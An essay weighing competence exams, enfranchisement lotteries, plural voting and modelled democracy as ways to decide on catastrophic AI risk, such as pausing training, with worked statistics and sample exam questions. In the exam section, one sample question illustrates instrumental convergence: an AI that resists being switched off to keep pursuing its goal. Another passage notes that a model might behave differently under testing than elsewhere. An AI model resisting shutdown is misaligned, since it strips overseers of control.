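# Competence exams and enfranchisement lotteries for decisions about AI risk

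## Two ways to choose who decides

Competence exams and enfranchisement lotteries are two ways to restrict voting to some citizens. Under a competence exam, people must pass a test of knowledge or reasoning to receive a vote or extra voting power. Under an enfranchisement lottery, a random draw excludes most citizens from a particular vote, and the few who remain must complete training before casting a ballot. Political philosophers developed both schemes for general elections, in response to the complaint that most voters know very little about what they are voting on.

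That complaint is stronger for decisions about AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. These decisions are technical, and a wrong one could harm people who had no part in making it. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, the danger starts while a company is still developing a system, because the system might escape control, or thieves might steal it and use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

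Companies currently make many of the decisions about AI risk. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and new legislation increasingly bases its reporting requirements on these frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Developers also set the thresholds meant to keep the risks acceptable, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. Small groups inside the companies handle the hard cases. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI and an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and a separate body of trustees.

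Even insiders find the work hard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and notes that the company shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that a handful of companies and a couple of governments are deciding for everyone else, and in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* she calls for assemblies and a worldwide consultation instead. Frazier writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that public demand for regulation has surged, but who should regulate is still an open question.

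### A test and a draw

Epistocracy is any system that gives more political power to people who know more by some official measure. According to *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, the philosopher David Estlund coined the word in 2003 for an idea with roots in Plato's *Republic*. Estlund uses it to mean rule by the wise, but most current proposals are more modest. Jason Brennan, the philosopher whose defence of epistocracy most of its critics target, would keep elections, courts and constitutional limits and change only who votes or how much each vote counts.

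The driving test is a familiar model for a competence exam, and Brennan (2011) makes the comparison in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. A driving examiner does not teach candidates or ask where they learned. Anyone who meets the standard gets a licence, and those who fail may try again. In a newspaper article, Brennan (2016) adds the examples of plumbers and hairdressers, who in many places need a licence to serve customers.

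Sortition means choosing people for a public task by random draw. Jury service is the familiar example and the nearest everyday match for an enfranchisement lottery. A court draws names from the adult population, and the people drawn must hear the evidence before they give a verdict. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra devised the enfranchisement lottery, which has two parts. The first, which *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* calls the exclusionary sortition, takes the vote away from everyone except a random sample, for that election only. The people in the sample are "pre-voters" until they complete the second part, a competence-building process of briefing and discussion meant to teach them about the options on the ballot. Brennan, in his short description of the scheme, puts the sample at 10,000 citizens, but López-Guerra leaves the number and most other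 details open.

### Brennan's argument from juries

Either design would take votes from people who now have them, and that needs a reason. Brennan's reason begins in a courtroom. His 2011 article described three faulty juries; his 2016 book *Against Democracy* has five, each trying a defendant for murder. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, sets them out beside the five electorates that Brennan matches to them:

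- **Ignorant.** The jurors ignore the evidence and refuse to read the transcript. Most of the voters pay no attention to the election or the issues.
- **Irrational.** The jurors follow the trial but decide by wishful thinking or bizarre conspiracy theories. The voters rely on wishful thinking too, helped by disreputable social science.
- **Impaired.** These jurors honestly try, and the case is too complicated for them. Much of the political debate is likewise beyond the voters.
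- **Immoral.** The jury convicts because it dislikes people of the defendant's race, religion or party. The electorate picks a white candidate over a Black one out of racism, or simply the better-looking one.
- **Corrupt.** Someone has bribed the jurors. The voters back a policy that benefits themselves and severely harms a minority, or seriously risks doing so.

Hardly anyone would want a court to enforce any of the five verdicts, which suggests that defendants have a right to a competent jury. Brennan generalizes this intuition into the competence principle, which covers decisions that, by force or the threat of it, cost people their life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects. Under it, imposing such a decision is unjust if the body that made it was incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made it in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

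The principle concerns how a body decides, so a jury that guesses violates it even if the verdict is correct. Brennan gives the example of a doctor who asks a witchdoctor for advice and prescribes whatever drug the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup spell. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. A jury also cannot justify a careless conviction to the defendant by pointing out that it judged every other case with care.

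Brennan extends his argument from juries to governments. A jury's decision is momentous for the defendant, who cannot walk away from it, and the same is true of much of what governments do. Bad monetary policy combined with high trade barriers can turn a recession into a depression, and misrepresented intelligence can start a war. He argues that citizens may therefore demand competence from officials, and also from voters, who choose the officials. In an electorate of *n* people, each voter holds only 1/*n* of the power, but it is power over other people, and Brennan denies that anyone has a basic right to that. He concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate and that universal suffrage violates it.

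This argument falls short of justifying rule by experts. Estlund had warned against the expert/boss fallacy, which is inferring that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to give orders. Brennan accepts the warning and replies that his principle only disqualifies people from holding power and leaves open who should hold it. Applied to AI, the argument might justify excluding people who know nothing about the question, but it would not justify handing the question to AI researchers.

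The wording of Brennan's principle refers to force and threats of force, and a company that releases a dangerous model coerces nobody. But one of his reasons for the principle is that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk, and that reason applies to the company. If the principle therefore covers AI companies, it first calls into question the competence of the boards and safety councils that decide now.

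### Ways to resist the step to voters

Brennan acknowledges that even if the electorate as a whole must decide competently, it does not follow that every voter must be competent. In some mathematical models, the errors of ignorant voters cancel out and a small informed minority decides the result (the "miracle of aggregation"). Brennan answers that most democratic theorists no longer think these models describe real democracies. He also argues, with another jury example, that if some jurors turned out to be rabid racists, the verdict would lose its authority even though the others were decent people.

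That seems correct for a jury. It is less obvious with millions of voters, where the natural measure is how often the whole electorate chooses well, because competent members do not guarantee a competent group. Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting voters for their observed competence will often be biased. Brennan has a more practical reply, which this objection does not defeat. Since a single vote almost never changes the result, voters have little reason to inform themselves, and the right may be unenforceable unless someone screens voters individually.

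Kogelmann finds a different weakness. He breaks Brennan's account of a competent voter into reasoning well, knowing current events and knowing some social science. An electorate with all three would not be ignorant, irrational or impaired, but it could still be immoral or corrupt. For instance, its members might vote to divide the property of people who have no vote among themselves. A competent voter therefore also needs moral knowledge and the will to act on it, and Kogelmann sees no way to test for the will, because people who lack it can lie. An exam on catastrophic AI risk would presumably pass many people who own shares in AI companies. They would have a financial stake in the decision, and a court would hardly seat a juror with such a stake in the verdict.

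Courts choose jurors without a knowledge exam. In the United States, as Brennan describes it, they draw potential jurors at random from the adults of an area and dismiss some for bias or certain kinds of incompetence. They can later overturn a verdict if they find that the jury reached it corruptly or incompetently. This looks more like López-Guerra's lottery than like a driving test, so one can accept the jury analogy and still think it supports a lottery rather than an exam. A court also has only a dozen or so people to screen, and examining a whole electorate would be a far larger and more expensive job.

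Courts can give a new trial to a defendant convicted by an incompetent jury, but nobody can rerun a decision about AI that ended in mass death or permanent loss of control. Anyone who accepts the right Brennan defends therefore has more reason here to check or build decision-makers' competence before they decide.

One can also accept the right and draw a milder conclusion. Bøyum (2018), in *The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself*, holds that the right gives each citizen a moral duty to learn about politics, but that the state may not make this duty a legal obligation. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* likewise derives an obligation on voters from Brennan's work. Such a duty leaves everyone's vote intact, even if they ignore it, so this approach leaves a lot to conscience when the stakes are this high. Theorists also object to ranking citizens by competence. Landa and Pevnick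 (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, call this the disagreement objection. Reasonable people will disagree about who is more competent, so nobody can justify such a ranking to all of them.

### Selecting people or training them

An exam looks for citizens who are already competent. A lottery takes citizens as they come and tries to make them competent.

| | Competence exam | Enfranchisement lottery |
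|---|---|---|
| Who votes | People who pass | People whose names come up and who complete the training |
| Starting assumption | Some citizens know enough already | Nobody knows enough yet |
| Where the knowledge comes from | Whatever people learned beforehand | The competence-building process |
| Who is left out | Those who fail, until they pass | Nearly everyone, for this vote only |
| Make-up of the electorate | May differ from the public in age, race or income | Roughly that of the public |
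| Everyday parallel | Driving test | Jury service |

The lottery assumes that nobody yet knows enough to decide. López-Guerra applies this assumption even to a resurrected John Stuart Mill, who would vote more or less at random if he had no idea what the options stood for. On a question about AI, the lottery would therefore send a machine-learning engineer and a baker through the same training. The engineer would pass most exams on the subject, but the field changes from month to month, so having passed an exam last year is weak evidence of knowing what this year's decision is about.

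López-Guerra reports that Brennan thinks selecting competent people is easier and more effective than trying to "breed" them. López-Guerra concedes that the exam has one clear advantage, because almost everyone who passes has the knowledge it tests, while some pre-voters will learn little from the training. He replies that the electorate should be judged by how well it chooses as a body.

Michele Giavazzi, a political theorist in Munich, proposes a scheme with neither a test nor a draw in *Citizens’ Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Citizens would keep the right to vote only if they took part in something like periodic training on political matters. Giavazzi's reason is that people who vote together are making a joint decision and so owe one another a responsible contribution to it, not that the training would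 improve results. The scheme keeps the lottery's training without excluding nearly everybody from the vote. However, the state would have to train the whole electorate, which for a single technical question about AI might mean either a very thin course or a very expensive one.

### From elections to AI

Both designs are for general elections. Brennan's exam would cover basic social science and facts about the candidates, and López-Guerra's pre-voters would also study the candidates. No one appears to have published a way to apply either design to decisions about AI, so any account of how they would work there is an extrapolation.

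Decisions about AI risk have a different starting point from general elections. In a general election, nearly every adult citizen already has a vote, and both designs take votes away. Citizens have no direct vote on whether a company may train or release a model, so a legislature that gave this decision to people who had passed an exam, or to trained pre-voters, would be giving some citizens a power that none of them has now. Those left out would complain that others had received something they had not. That is a milder complaint than having lost a vote, though people may still resent it.

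The closest current proposals are for citizens' assemblies, which are randomly drawn groups that hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose one on the speed of AI development, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Xiyue (2026), who is drawn to assemblies, asks in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* which questions about AI they suit. Like López-Guerra's lottery, an assembly picks people at random and briefs them. But its members normally advise someone else who decides, and other citizens keep their votes, whereas under the lottery only the few who were drawn and trained would decide.

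## How a competence exam would distribute power

To turn test scores into political power, a state would have to choose the questions, test people, set a pass mark and decide what those who pass are entitled to. Each step would change who decides, for example, whether AI companies must pause the training of models more powerful than today's. If opinion on a pause were closely divided, some of these steps could change the outcome.

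### Choosing the questions

Brennan would take the questions from existing tests. Kogelmann quotes his suggestions from *Against Democracy*: the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters; the exam for immigrants who apply for US citizenship; and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in economics and political science, which American high-school students take for college credit. Brennan would require a score of at least three out of five on the AP exams.

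These tests measure different things. Knowledge questions in political surveys are mostly about who holds power. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) gives examples such as which office a named person holds and which party has the majority in each house of Congress. The citizenship exam covers American government and history. An officer asks up to 20 questions aloud from a list of 128, and applicants pass with 12 correct answers, according to the US immigration agency's *2025 Civics Test 128 Questions and Answers* (USCIS, 2025). The agency publishes the answers with the questions, so applicants can pass by memorizing them. The AP economics exams come closest to the social science that Brennan wants voters to know.

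A short quiz can measure political knowledge better than one might expect. Ahlstrom-Vij cites work by the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who found that scores on as few as five ANES questions correlate with interviewers' ratings of how informed people are. They also found that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others.

But the people in those surveys had no reason to prepare. Kogelmann, discussing how to detect moral motivation, points out that once a trait earns people the vote, those who want the vote will acquire the trait, and it will no longer indicate anything else. The same would happen with a quiz. Someone who can name the Speaker of the House today probably follows politics, but if knowing the name earned people a vote, they would just learn the name. Brennan even imagines test-preparation companies offering classes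 for the voter exam.

Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, doubts that anyone knows what should go on a competence exam. It is unclear whether knowing how a bill becomes law makes people better judges of policy, or how an examiner should treat someone who knows economics at a doctoral level but cannot find Iraq on a map. A more basic problem is that nobody designed Brennan's suggested tests with AI in mind, so a vote on pausing AI training would need its own questions.

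Brennan's political reason for borrowing a test is that a party would find it harder to rig one that is widely accepted. The literacy tests of the segregated American South show why rigging is a worry. Alternatively, citizens could choose the exam by democratic vote, since they might know what makes a good voter even if they cannot say what a tariff does.

Governments do change existing tests, though. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS implements updated naturalization civics test* (2025), the US government introduced a longer citizenship exam in December 2020, returned to the older one under President Biden and brought back a modified version of the longer one in 2025.

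### Testing people

Brennan's exam would be open to everyone. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, even a three-year-old prodigy could qualify, because a direct test of competence would make the voting age unnecessary. Estlund worries that unequal voting leaves some people permanently under the rule of others, and Brennan answers that almost anyone willing to make the effort could eventually pass. That answer works reasonably well for elections, which happen every few years. But a vote on pausing AI training might happen only once and at short notice, and someone who failed the exam could easily have no chance to retake it before the vote.

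Some competent people would fail the exam however often they took it. Brennan's example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports some of them. If the sister has good credentials, her support may be all the evidence Sally needs to vote well, and an exam cannot easily detect that. I expect many people are in Sally's position on AI, since most people with a sensible opinion about it probably got it from somebody they trust.

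Testing also takes money and time. Mulligan expects an exam to deter people from taking part in politics at all, and notes that because knowledge changes, the state would have to either pay for regular retests or rely on old results. The results of an exam on AI would go out of date quickly.

### Setting the pass mark

López-Guerra treats competence as a threshold that depends on the task. An MIT mathematician is no more competent at adding single digits than anyone else who has learned basic arithmetic, so a higher score on a harder test would be irrelevant. The pass mark should therefore match what the task requires. However, nobody knows what score would show that a person can judge whether to pause AI training, and any test will wrongly pass some people and wrongly fail others.

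In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 are competent to judge the pause. A lenient test passes 85% of the competent people and 15% of the others, while a strict test passes 60% of the competent people and 3% of the others.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people who pass | 255 | 180 |
| Other people who pass | 105 | 21 |
| Total who pass | 360 | 201 |
| Share of passers who are not competent | 29% | 10% |
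| Competent people who fail | 45 | 120 |

The strict test produces a more competent electorate, but only by excluding 120 of the 300 people who should have a vote. How well either test works also depends on how common competence is. If *c* is the competent share of the population, and the test passes a share *s* of competent people and a share *f* of the others, then

$$\text{share of passers who are not competent} = \frac{(1-c)f}{cs + (1-c)f}.$$

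On a technical question, *c* may be small. If only 100 of the 1,000 were competent, the lenient test would pass 85 of them and 135 others, so 61% of the electorate would be incompetent. Under the strict test, 31% still would be.

If everyone could take the strict test up to three times, and each attempt were independent of the others, about 281 of the original 300 competent people would pass, along with 61 others. More competent people and fewer others would pass than with a single lenient test. The real gain would be smaller, because people who fail for lack of knowledge will tend to fail again, and people who cram may pass without understanding much.

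The way incompetent people vote determines which mistake does more damage. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which Mulligan sets out, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each person votes independently and is right more than half the time. If each person is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time.

Suppose the 300 competent people are each right about the pause 60% of the time and the other 700 are guessing. A majority of all 1,000 would be right about 97% of the time, and either test would raise that to over 99%, so the exam hardly matters. But if the other 700 share a misconception and are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of all 1,000 would be right less than 1% of the time. The lenient test would raise that to about 94%, and the strict test to about 99%. The case for an exam, and for a strict one,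 is therefore much stronger if uninformed people tend to err in the same direction. These figures are too high for every electorate that is right on average, because they assume independent votes, and people who follow the same news about AI will often make the same mistakes.

The number of questions also affects who passes. USCIS (2025) changed the citizenship pass mark from six correct answers out of ten to twelve out of twenty, which is 60% either way. If we treat each question as an independent draw, someone who knows half the answers would pass the ten-question exam about 38% of the time and the twenty-question exam about 25%. Someone who knows 70% of the answers would pass the shorter exam about 85% of the time and the longer one about 89%. The longer exam is therefore less likely to pass the first person wrongly or fail the second wrongly.

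The people who run an exam can also change the passing standard. The College Board, which owns the AP exams, reset the standard for US government in 2024, as it had for the two economics exams a year earlier. Its *Past AP United States Government and Politics Score Distributions* shows that the share of students scoring three or higher in US government rose from 49.2% in 2023 to 73.0% in 2024, and reached 76% in 2026. The new method, described in *Updates and Information About Verifying AP Score Standards*, combines the views of hundreds of experts with detailed data on student performance.

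The head of the AP programme defended the change in an interview with Education Week (2024). He said that small panels of teachers and professors used to adjust the pass rates by their own judgment and made larger changes, as in 2013, when one panel cut AP Biology scores by 74 percent. Education Next's *Grade Inflation Sends AP Test Scores Soaring* (2024) accuses the College Board of bowing to pressure to reduce failure rates. Whichever account is right, if a score of three had carried a vote, the same number of candidates would have produced nearly 50 percent more voters in 2024 than in 2023.

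Brennan accepts that a pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and compares it to the voting age, which also excludes some people who would vote competently. Brennan thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as the voting age, which most of us tolerate. But age is easy to check, everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, and a board of experts can't change it the year before a vote, as it could with a pass mark.

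### A vote, or extra votes

The simplest use of the result is to let only those who pass vote on the pause. With the lenient test, 360 people would vote and 181 of them could decide for all 1,000. Kogelmann quotes Brennan's prediction that if the United States adopted such an exam now, those who passed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men.

Kogelmann adds that a vote protects people even if they never use it, because politicians know that a neglected group might turn out next time. People who failed the exam would lose this protection. A government deciding who should bear the burdens of a pause, or the dangers of carrying on, would have less reason to consider them.

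A milder use of a competence exam is to give extra votes to people who pass. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that everyone should have a voice, but not an equal one. He thought it was an insult to be counted for nothing, but that only a fool takes offence when someone who understands the subject better counts for more. Mill would have given two or more votes to groups such as employers, bankers, members of the professions and university graduates. He relied on occupations and degrees because there was no national system of examinations. He also wanted voluntary examinations, so that even the poorest person in the country could earn extra votes.

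Mill insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outweigh everyone else. How many votes they can have therefore depends on the pass mark. If the 360 people who pass the lenient test get even one extra vote each, they have 720 votes against the other 640 and can impose or block a pause by themselves. The 201 who pass the strict test could have three votes each and still have only 603 against 799.

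Mulligan offers a mathematical argument for unequal votes. A patient must choose between two treatments, one of which will save his life, and asks five doctors. Four are interns who are each right 60% of the time, and the fifth is a specialist who is right 75% of the time. Following the majority gives the patient a 73.4% chance of survival, which is slightly worse than just obeying the specialist. The best rule weights each doctor by the logarithm of the odds of being right,

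$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *p* is the doctor's probability of being right. That gives each intern a weight of about 0.41 and the specialist about 1.10. The specialist then prevails if at least one intern agrees, and the patient's chances rise to 76.3%.

To weight votes on an AI pause this way, the state would need to know how likely each citizen is to be right about the pause, and an exam score does not provide that probability. Mulligan would drop the exam and estimate each person's reliability from past votes, using a procedure called Q. Roughly, Q gives more weight to people who have tended to vote with large majorities, judges the past votes again using the new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing. In a simulation with seven voters and eleven elections, simple majorities chose correctly in six elections and Q in all eleven. But Q needs a record of how each person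 voted, so the ballot could not be fully secret, and a first vote on AI would have no past votes on that subject to use.

### A council with a veto

Brennan's third use of the exam would leave elections as they are and add a council, open to anyone who passes, that could block legislation. The council could not make law, appoint officials or issue regulations. Kogelmann compares it to a proposal by the economist Bryan Caplan to let the US president's Council of Economic Advisers veto laws that make no economic sense.

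Such a council would let the most knowledgeable citizens block a pause in AI training but not start one, unless the law already required permission to train. The council could strike down a law that paused training, but it would have nothing to veto if the legislature did nothing and companies carried on training.

A veto preserves whatever happens when no new law passes, which for AI is currently more training. If a standing law instead banned the largest training runs until the legislature voted to allow them, the council could veto the permission and keep the ban in place. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe should therefore want the ban in place before the council is created, while someone who mainly fears needless regulation should want the council first.

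### The simulated oracle

Brennan proposes the simulated oracle as a way to use an exam without giving power to the groups that pass most often. Everyone votes, takes the exam and gives their demographic details. In the version Kogelmann describes, people who pass vote on behalf of themselves and the members of their demographic group who failed.

Suppose a population of 1,000 has two groups. Group A has 600 people, half of whom pass the exam, and 60% of those who pass favour a pause. Group B has 400 people, of whom 20% pass, and 30% of those who pass favour a pause.

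| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| People who pass | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Passers who favour a pause | 180 | 24 | 204 |
| Share of passers in favour | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Votes for a pause after reweighting | 360 | 120 | 480 |

If only passers vote, the pause wins with 54%. But Group B makes up 40% of the population and only 21% of the passers. The oracle weights each group by its share of the population, so with the same opinions and scores, support becomes 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%, and the pause loses.

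López-Guerra sees the protection against demographic bias as a considerable advantage over a plain exam, but he notes that the oracle still relies on a competence test. In the example, the opinions of the 620 people who failed do not count toward the decision about the pause, and these people affect the result only through the size of their group. Reweighting also cannot remove a bias that the people in a group who passed share but the rest of the group does not.

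Passers in Group B have more power than those in Group A, because each in effect casts five votes instead of two. If five of Group B's passers switched to backing the pause, the pause would win with 505 votes. Under the plain exam, fourteen passers would have to switch sides for the pause to lose its majority. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and sorting the same passers by age or income instead could produce a different winner.

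Ahlstrom-Vij has developed a more sophisticated version, called modelled democracy, which uses everyone's answers, including those of people who know a little, rather than simply copying the views of those who pass. A statistical model estimates how support for a policy varies with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike. A statistician then sets everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leaves their other characteristics unchanged, and calculates how likely each person would be to support the policy. The result is the average of these probabilities.

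Ahlstrom-Vij tried this on the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. The model raised support for remaining from the 49.4% reported in the survey to 54.5%. Leaving out party identity and union membership gave 55.7%, and adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the original model gave 51.9%. All three versions produced a majority for remaining, but the size of the shift ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. In a closer vote, the choice of model could decide the result. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models, but somebody would still have to decide which models are reasonable.

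Shifts of this size are common. The political scientist Scott Althaus, whose work Ahlstrom-Vij builds on, found an average difference of 6.5 points between actual and modelled opinion across survey questions. Election results change less often. Modelling fully informed voters changed none of six US presidential results, probably one of six in Canada and two of six in Sweden. A yes-or-no vote on pausing AI training would be more like a survey question than an American election, so if opinion were evenly split, an adjustment could easily decide the result.

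Ahlstrom-Vij would not use the method with a reasonably complex model on fewer than about 1,000 voters, which rules out a company's board or safety council. If hardly anyone got full marks on a test about AI, the statistician would also be estimating the opinions of fully informed people from very few examples.

Ahlstrom-Vij objects to calling the scheme epistocracy, since everyone takes part, and argues that what people really want is what they would want if they were informed. Someone who backs a policy because of a factual mistake, and later discovers the mistake, regrets that choice in a way they would not regret a stranger's. That seems right about many mistakes, but it is harder to accept when the correction comes from a model and the voter has learned nothing that would change their mind. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people accept decisions they dislike if they feel heard, and would replace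 the ballot with long face-to-face interviews about voters' opinions and reasons. I doubt that would satisfy people who wanted a pause and won the count of actual votes, but lost the modelled count.

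## What an exam on AI catastrophe would ask

Brennan would rather borrow a test than write one, and researchers have already written many tests of what people know about AI. If those tests cover catastrophe, they are the obvious source of exam questions for a vote on pausing AI training.

### Existing tests of AI knowledge

AI literacy usually means the ability to understand AI, use it and judge its output. A 2024 review summarized in *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026) assessed 16 validated scales for measuring it. Many such scales ask people to rate their own ability. An exam would need questions with right and wrong answers instead, because anyone who wanted a vote could rate themselves highly.

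In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) present AICOS, one of the more thorough tests of that sort. They collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, cut them to 107, tried those on 514 people in Germany, and kept the 51 multiple-choice questions that worked best. The questions cover six areas: understanding AI, applying it, recognizing it, creating it, its ethics, and generative AI. One question asks what a prompt is.

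AICOS seems to be a valid test. People with a background in computer science did better on it, and scores correlated moderately (*r* = 0.42) with results on a short technical quiz. People with a university degree averaged 31.0 points and everyone else 26.9, so a state that used AICOS to select voters would probably get an electorate with too many graduates, much as Brennan predicts for his own exam.

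None of the six areas is about catastrophe, although the ethics area includes safety in a list of values. Other recent tests aren't about it either. SAIL4ALL has 56 statements that adults mark as true or false (*Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)*, 2026). Its themes are what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it (*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, 2025). Mehou, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave 6,746 new students at two American universities a generative AI literacy test about working with tools such as ChatGPT. *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge* (2026) describes a scale from July 2026 that adds "societal" knowledge, where a question about catastrophe would fit best.

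The most prominent test will be an hour-long assessment of media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international study of 15-year-olds. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of its framework, lists risks that pupils should be able to handle, such as scams, deepfakes, addictive feeds and echo chambers. The gravest risk it lists is that manipulation campaigns could sway elections and destabilize democracies. Sample tasks in the slides for the *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment* include deciding whether to share something online and flagging AI-generated content.

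These are sensible things to teach teenagers, but someone could probably get full marks on any of these tests without hearing a single argument about AI catastrophe. A state that wanted an exam on the subject would therefore have to write most of the questions itself.

An examiner can fairly mark a question if well-informed people who disagree about the pause would still agree on the answer. This rule allows questions about settled facts, concepts and how to read evidence, but excludes questions about disputed predictions and values.

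### Facts, concepts and evidence

Two sample questions on settled facts, one technical and one legal:

> How does a language model learn to write?
>
> - (a) Engineers write a rule for each kind of sentence.
> - (b) It picks up statistical patterns from a huge body of existing text.
> - (c) It stores a list of answers and looks them up.

> What did Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require of companies that supply or operate AI systems?
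>
> - (a) To buy insurance against catastrophes.
> - (b) To make sure their staff have enough AI skills.
> - (c) To get a licence before training a model.

The answer to both is (b). Vargas-Madriz and colleagues describe training the same way in their framework, and anyone can look up the law. Supporters and opponents of a pause would accept both answers.

The questions also have some bearing on the vote. Someone who thinks engineers write a model's rules by hand may suppose that engineers can fix a dangerous model by deleting the bad rule. Someone who thinks companies already need a licence may see little point in a pause. Correct answers to these questions don't show that a person would judge the pause well, but a wrong answer reveals a mistake that could mislead them.

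Concepts are harder to test fairly. A central one in AI safety is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. A question about it might read:

> An AI system's goal is to design better batteries. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, why might it resist being switched off?
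>
> - (a) It would have come to fear death.
> - (b) It could not design batteries while it was off.
> - (c) Its makers would have told it to protect itself.

The answer is (b), and an examiner can mark it because the question includes the words "according to the idea". A sceptic can explain instrumental convergence without believing it, just as a student can explain a Catholic doctrine without believing it. If the examiner dropped those words and asked whether advanced AI really would resist, the answer would be a disputed prediction. In Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 51% of the AI experts surveyed agreed with a similar claim.

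The remaining markable questions test whether people can draw the right conclusion from evidence. The most basic skill is working out an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability:

> There is a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of an accident that would kill a million people. A safety measure would halve that chance. How many lives would it save on average?

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives, so a measure that halves the chance saves 500 lives on average. A voter who treats the chance as zero will see no reason for the measure, and one who thinks only of the million deaths will overrate it.

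Voters would also need to understand what a safety test shows:

> A model would misbehave in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. Testers put it through 300 independent simulated emergencies. How likely is it to get through all of them without misbehaving?
>
> - (a) Less than 1%.
> - (b) About 26%.
> - (c) About 74%.

The answer is (c), because 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. If a company announces 300 clean runs, that is good evidence that its model doesn't misbehave in as many as 1 of every 100 emergencies, since a model that did would have only about a 5% chance of a clean record. It is weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would still be alarming if each failure could kill millions. This assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and a further question could cover what follows if it does not.

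Evidence questions look like the best material for an exam. Examiners can change the numbers each time, so candidates can't memorize the answers, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI companies. But these questions mostly measure numeracy, so someone who is good with numbers and knows nothing about AI might do very well.

### Predictions and values

The question that matters most to a vote on a pause is one that no examiner can mark:

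> How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe this century?
>
> - (a) Less than 1%.
> - (b) Between 1% and 10%.
> - (c) Between 10% and 50%.
> - (d) More than 50%.

Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a much larger survey of machine-learning researchers, which Field also cites, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. About 60% of those researchers would fail if the answer key counted only estimates above 10% as correct, and about 40% would fail if it counted only estimates of 10% or less.

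A little algebra shows how such a key would settle the policy. Suppose voters simply weigh costs against benefits. They should then support a pause if

$$p \times r \times K > 1,$$

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a pause, *r* is the share of that chance that the pause would remove, and *K* is how many times worse the catastrophe would be than the pause. If *r* is one tenth and *K* is 1,000, the pause is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. With a key that says *p* is more than 10%, everyone who passes and believes their own answers should vote for the pause. With a key that says *p* is less than 1%, they should all vote against it. Either way, the examiners have made the decision before anyone votes.

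Both *p* and *r* are predictions, but *K* depends largely on values, such as how much weight people give to future generations or to the medicines that a pause might delay. If *K* were 50 instead of 1,000, the pause would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 20%. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 15% could therefore vote differently without either having made a mistake. An exam that marked only predictions would leave this disagreement to the voters, who would have nothing left to decide if it marked values too.

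A question about values might read:

> What is the highest chance of human extinction that a company may accept to find a cure for cancer?
>
> - (a) None at all.
> - (b) 1 in a million.
> - (c) 1 in 1,000.
> - (d) 1 in 100.

Even if moral questions like this have correct answers, as some philosophers believe, an examiner has no source for them that people who chose differently would accept. Some people would reject the formula above because they think nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, however large the benefit.

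Marking such questions would also reward dishonesty. A candidate who knew the answer key could give the approved probability and then vote the other way, so the exam would exclude the dissenters who answered honestly. Kogelmann argues that a competent voter needs moral knowledge, but an exam that left out values would pass someone who understood the risks and did not care whether people died.

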